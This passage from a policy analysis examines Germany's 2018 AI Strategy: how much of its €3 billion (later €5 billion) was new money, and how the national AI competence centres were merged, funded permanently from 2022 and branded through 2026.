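The restriction to weak AI was reasonable for a research and industry programme in 2018, and it suited the centres' work. It also determined which risks the government addressed. The Strategy includes measures against discrimination, manipulation, cyberattacks and decisions nobody can explain, but none for keeping control of systems more capable than people.

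The main promise on safety was to fund research into explainable and transparent AI. The government saw explainability as the key to public trust and necessary for meeting legal requirements. It would adapt the law if it had to.

On explainability and robustness, the Strategy mostly turned the ministry's existing research priorities into national policy. The ministry had already made both priorities in the programme that funded the machine learning centres. The government also suggested making AI systems more resilient by backing them up with traditionally programmed emergency software, much like the second control system the ministry's experts had wanted for self-driving cars.

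### How much of the €3 billion was new

The Strategy cites €500 million that the government allocated in the 2019 federal budget for "2019 and the following years". This sum is part of the about €3 billion that the Strategy cites for 2018 to 2025.

Most of the other €2.5 billion was to come from a share of the planned increase in federal research spending. The coalition parties had agreed in March that Germany should spend at least 3.5% of its gross domestic product on research and development by 2025, a target they shared with the Länder and business. The money would be new to AI, but the government had planned to spend it on research anyway.

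Only the €500 million, a sixth of the total, was clearly added for the Strategy. Peter Altmaier, the economics minister, said "we will make available €3 billion", but the wording in the Strategy's summary was more cautious, stating that the government "intends to provide" it. Some measures were already under way and in the government's financial plan, and the period began in 2018, although most of that year was over. The government did not say whether the existing grants for the machine learning centres counted towards the total.

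The increase was probably still large. Spread evenly over eight years, €3 billion is €375 million a year, almost 14 times the €27 million that Harhoff and colleagues had estimated. The two figures are not directly comparable, because theirs covers a few research programmes, while the Strategy also includes support for start-ups, training and advice for small companies.

The government expected business, science and the Länder to at least match its own funding, for a total of at least €6 billion. Its online announcement mentions "an additional six billion euros", but this figure is apparently the total. Neither document contains a commitment from companies or the Länder to pay their share.

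According to the announcement, the money would go mainly into research, but the government did not specify how much of it the network of twelve centres would receive.

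## What the Strategy changed for the centres after 2018

By November 2019 the government had kept two of its promises to the centres. The centres had submitted plans for expansion, an advisory council with international members had approved the plans, and the research ministry was doubling the centres' funding until 2022. *Zwischenbericht Ein Jahr KI-Strategie*, the federal government's interim report on the Strategy's first year, announced the increase but gave no sums.

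### Twice the money until 2022

According to TU Berlin's *KI-Leuchtturm in Berlin* (2020), a press release issued jointly with the ministry and the state of Berlin in January, the ministry had originally planned €64 million for the centres for 2019 to 2022 and was now adding another €64 million. The original sum almost certainly included funding for DFKI. The four machine learning grants came to about €30 million and BBDC's second phase to €7.5 million, so even if ScaDS received as much as BBDC, the total without DFKI would be only about €45 million.

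The two Berlin centres received €18 million of the new money, which brought their federal funding for the four years to more than €32 million. The state of Berlin paid for eight new AI professorships at TU Berlin and the Freie Universität, and had already set aside €3.5 million for them in its budget at the time. The ministry was also talking to the other Länder about increasing teaching capacity at their centres.

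In December 2019, ML2R, the centre in Dortmund and Bonn, announced that it would receive €8 million more by the end of 2022, enough for up to 25 new research posts (ML2R, 2019). If its first grant was about €7 million, this more than doubled its funding. The centre added two core research areas, machine learning on quantum computers and trustworthy machine learning. For the first, it wanted to use a prototype in Sankt Augustin. By the second, it meant good models and applications that are fair, transparent, reliable, secure and protective of privacy. Its researchers wanted algorithms that cope better with uncertainty about a model and its predictions, because people were starting to use machine learning in self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. ML2R had worked on correctness, fairness and robustness from the start, so this second area was less new than the announcement suggested.

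Berlin and the Rhine-Ruhr region thus received €26 million of the extra €64 million. The other €38 million was for Munich, Tübingen, Dresden/Leipzig and DFKI, but the press release does not list each centre's share. An even split would have given each about €9.5 million, more than any of the three known first grants for machine learning centres.

In June 2020 the governing coalition raised the Strategy's budget from €3 billion to €5 billion as part of its Covid-19 recovery package. The government's December 2020 update of the Strategy (Bundesregierung 2020) lists long-term support for the centres among the uses of this money, along with supercomputers and better access to data.

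The ministries were slow to spend much of the Strategy's budget. In September 2021 Anna Christmann, a Green member of parliament, asked the government how much it had spent. VDE dialog (2022), the magazine of a German engineering association, reports that almost €3.5 billion had gone into the ministries' budgets by then, but that they had spent only €346.5 million.

### Five university centres instead of six

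The new money for Berlin came with a merger of BBDC and BZML, which already had the same two leaders and host university, into the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD). DLR Projektträger dates the merger to 2019, while TU Berlin's *Millionenförderung für KI-Forschung „made in Berlin“* (2022) dates it to 2020. Both dates are defensible, because the advisory council approved the expansion plans in 2019 and BIFOLD's funding period counts from that year, but the partners only announced the merger on 15 January 2020.

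The clearest case of a Big Data centre becoming an AI centre was in Saxony, where "Scalable Data Services and Solutions" became "Scalable Data Analytics and Artificial Intelligence" (ScaDS.AI), though data remained central to its research. DLR Projektträger describes ScaDS.AI as an extension of the old centre that studies what high-quality data and formalised knowledge AI systems need to make reliable predictions. It also works on privacy-preserving machine learning. By 2022 it had 17 research topics in five areas, one of which was responsible AI, and it had kept its service centre.

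ML2R became the Lamarr Institute for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in July 2022. It is named after Hedy Lamarr, the Austrian-American inventor who did pioneering work on the forerunners of Bluetooth and WLAN. The institute's main idea, "Triangular AI", is to train systems with knowledge and context as well as data. ML2R had already tried this with its demonstrators for receipts and court judgments.

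The Munich and Tübingen centres kept their names. Munich grew the most visibly, from 15 research teams to more than 50 by 2022, according to idw.

The merger reduced the number of university centres from six to five. In its 2020 update, the government still counted "six existing" centres because it now included DFKI. It planned to set up application hubs and link them with these six centres to form a network of at least twelve "centres and hubs". It also planned innovation centres for intelligent mobility as part of the network.

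The 2018 wording allowed this, although the government had also promised to establish further centres. Still, merging two groups with the same leaders made more sense than keeping them apart to raise the total. In September 2025 the German government's OECD contact point submitted an entry on the network to the OECD's database of AI policies. *Network of German Centres of Excellence for AI Research* (2025) lists the same six members and no hubs.

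### Permanent funding from July 2022

The long-term agreement with the Länder took two years. On 13 November 2020 the Joint Science Conference (GWK), in which the federal government and the Länder decide on research they fund together, unanimously adopted an agreement on the five university centres. Under the terms in GWK's *Bund und Länder stärken die Förderung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2020), permanent funding would replace a centre's project grant on 1 January 2022 if the centre passed a scientific review. The federal government would pay up to €50 million a year for all five centres, and each Land would match the federal payment to its own centre. The maximum federal payment to any one centre was between €7.5 million and €12.5 million a year.

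Paying half was a considerable commitment for the five Länder. At the same meeting, the GWK approved a programme for AI in university teaching. The federal government would pay 90% of its cost, but the programme was limited to four years.

An international panel evaluated the centres in 2021, and all five passed. A joint committee of the federal government and the Länder then set their budgets on 17 December, two weeks before the planned start. The funding began on 1 July 2022, six months late, perhaps partly because the budgets were decided so late. The doubled project grants ran until the end of 2022, which also helped the two former Big Data centres, whose second phase had been due to end in September 2021.

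According to TU Berlin, each centre was to receive between €19.2 million and €22 million a year from 2023. BIFOLD is at the top of that range. The five centres share about €100 million a year, which leaves an average of about €19.5 million for each of the other four. In the table, the figure for the Lamarr Institute is an average over six and a half years, and those for Munich and Dresden/Leipzig are estimates from the total.

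| Centre today | Earlier centres | Federal and state funding per year |
|---|---|---|
| BIFOLD | BBDC, BZML | €22 million |
| Lamarr Institute | ML2R | about €19 million |
| MCML | the same centre, as a project | €19 million to €20 million |
| ScaDS.AI | ScaDS | €19 million to €20 million |
| Tübingen AI Center | the same centre, as a project | just under €20 million |

The committee set these budgets at very similar levels, although the agreement would have allowed one centre to receive €15 million a year and another €25 million. No centre lost its funding in either review. Harhoff and colleagues had asked the government in 2018 to award money competitively. The centres had won their first grants in competitions, but the permanent money went to the centres that already existed, in nearly equal shares.

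Funding for the smaller centres rose sharply. Tübingen's annual funding rose twelvefold from its first grant of about €1.65 million a year. In Berlin the federal contribution grew much less, from an average of about €8 million a year to €11 million, and most of the increase came from the state. The centres also came much closer to the institutes that ELLIS had proposed, with annual budgets of up to €30 million. Tübingen was also to get an ELLIS institute, for which the private Hector Foundation gave €100 million.

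The centres received about €300 million, or 6% of the Strategy's €5 billion budget. This total combines the doubled grants, which included DFKI, with the federal half of the centres' permanent funding, which comes to at most €175 million from July 2022 to the end of 2025, when the Strategy's budget period ended.

Permanent funding removed the seven-year limit of the 2017 call and changed what centres could offer their staff. ScaDS.AI planned up to twelve new AI professorships in Dresden and Leipzig, plus one for a leading researcher from abroad under the Humboldt programme. TU Dresden's *Eins von fünf* (2022) quotes Bettina Stark-Watzinger, then research minister, as saying that the centres now had the security to work on longer and more complex questions.

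A permanently funded centre can still have a budget set for only a limited period. In *KI made in Nordrhein-Westfalen* (2022), North Rhine-Westphalia's science ministry (MKW NRW) announced about €126 million for the Lamarr Institute "initially" until 2028. The institute has no end date, but the governments had named a sum only for the first six and a half years.

DFKI has a separate funding arrangement. It announced that the federal government and seven Länder had agreed to give it an additional €22 million a year, half of it federal. After an international commission evaluated DFKI's work, the ministry promised its share of up to €11 million a year for seven years, according to DFKI's *Successful evaluation* (2022). DFKI, which the government singled out in 2018, therefore has an end date for this money, unlike the five university centres.

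### The centres in 2025 and 2026

The six centres form a loose network. DFKI describes it as a cooperation that is not a company and in which no partner may represent another. Other institutions represent the university centres. For example, TU Berlin acts for BIFOLD and the Fraunhofer Society acts for the Lamarr Institute.

The OECD entry lists the network as active, but the ministry's finances have become tighter. The federal audit office's *Information über die Entwicklung des Einzelplans 30* (Bundesrechnungshof, 2025) puts the ministry's draft budget for 2026 at €21.3 billion, €1.1 billion less than the year before. The ministry also had to save €431 million during the year. The auditors expected these savings to fall mainly on the more flexible parts of the budget, because the ministry has promised regular increases to large research organisations, such as the Max Planck Society, under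 a separate pact.

The university centres are not part of that pact. In 2020 the GWK announced a ceiling of €50 million a year for them and mentioned no annual increase. If the ceiling stays the same, rising wages will gradually reduce the number of researchers they can employ, though this is a much smaller problem than the end of a project grant would be.

Official accounts have become vague about the centres' age. The GWK wrote in 2020 that the federal government had funded the five centres "since 2019", which is right for the expansion but not for the centres themselves. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022), from Baden-Württemberg's science ministry (MWK), refers to "five new AI centres" and credits the Strategy with laying the foundation for them. It correctly traces the Tübingen centre to the federal programme for machine learning, but dates that programme to 2018 instead of 2017. The OECD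 entry gives 2025 as the network's start year. A reader relying on these documents would easily conclude that the Strategy created the centres.

### What became of "AI made in Germany"

By December 2020 the government was mainly promoting "AI Made in Europe" and wanted European AI to be known for responsible development for the common good. The update used "AI made in Germany" as the name of a planned German AI prize, which would come out of a series of competitions. The prize would reward a few outstanding entries instead of showing buyers whether a product met a standard, as the quality mark of 2018 would have done. The government still wanted standards and testing for safe AI but pursued them under other names.

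When permanent funding began in 2022, the Länder adapted the slogan "AI made in Germany". TU Berlin and the state of Berlin advertised AI research "made in Berlin", and North Rhine-Westphalia advertised AI "made in Nordrhein-Westfalen". Baden-Württemberg's science minister promised technology "made in The Länd", borrowing the state's advertising slogan. The Lamarr Institute's work on certifying AI systems was closer to the original idea of a quality mark than these slogans were.

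The research ministry (BMFTR) has since returned to the national label. In its *Roadmap Künstliche Intelligenz*, a leaflet from May 2026, it promises to strengthen AI "Made in Germany", which it describes as trustworthy, secure and in keeping with European values. The wording is close to that of 2018, but the aims are different. The ministry wants AI to account for 10% of Germany's economic output by 2030, and it plans more computing capacity, a frontier AI model and at least three European laboratories to develop such models. The competence centres do not appear in the leaflet, which is too short to cover everything the ministry funds.
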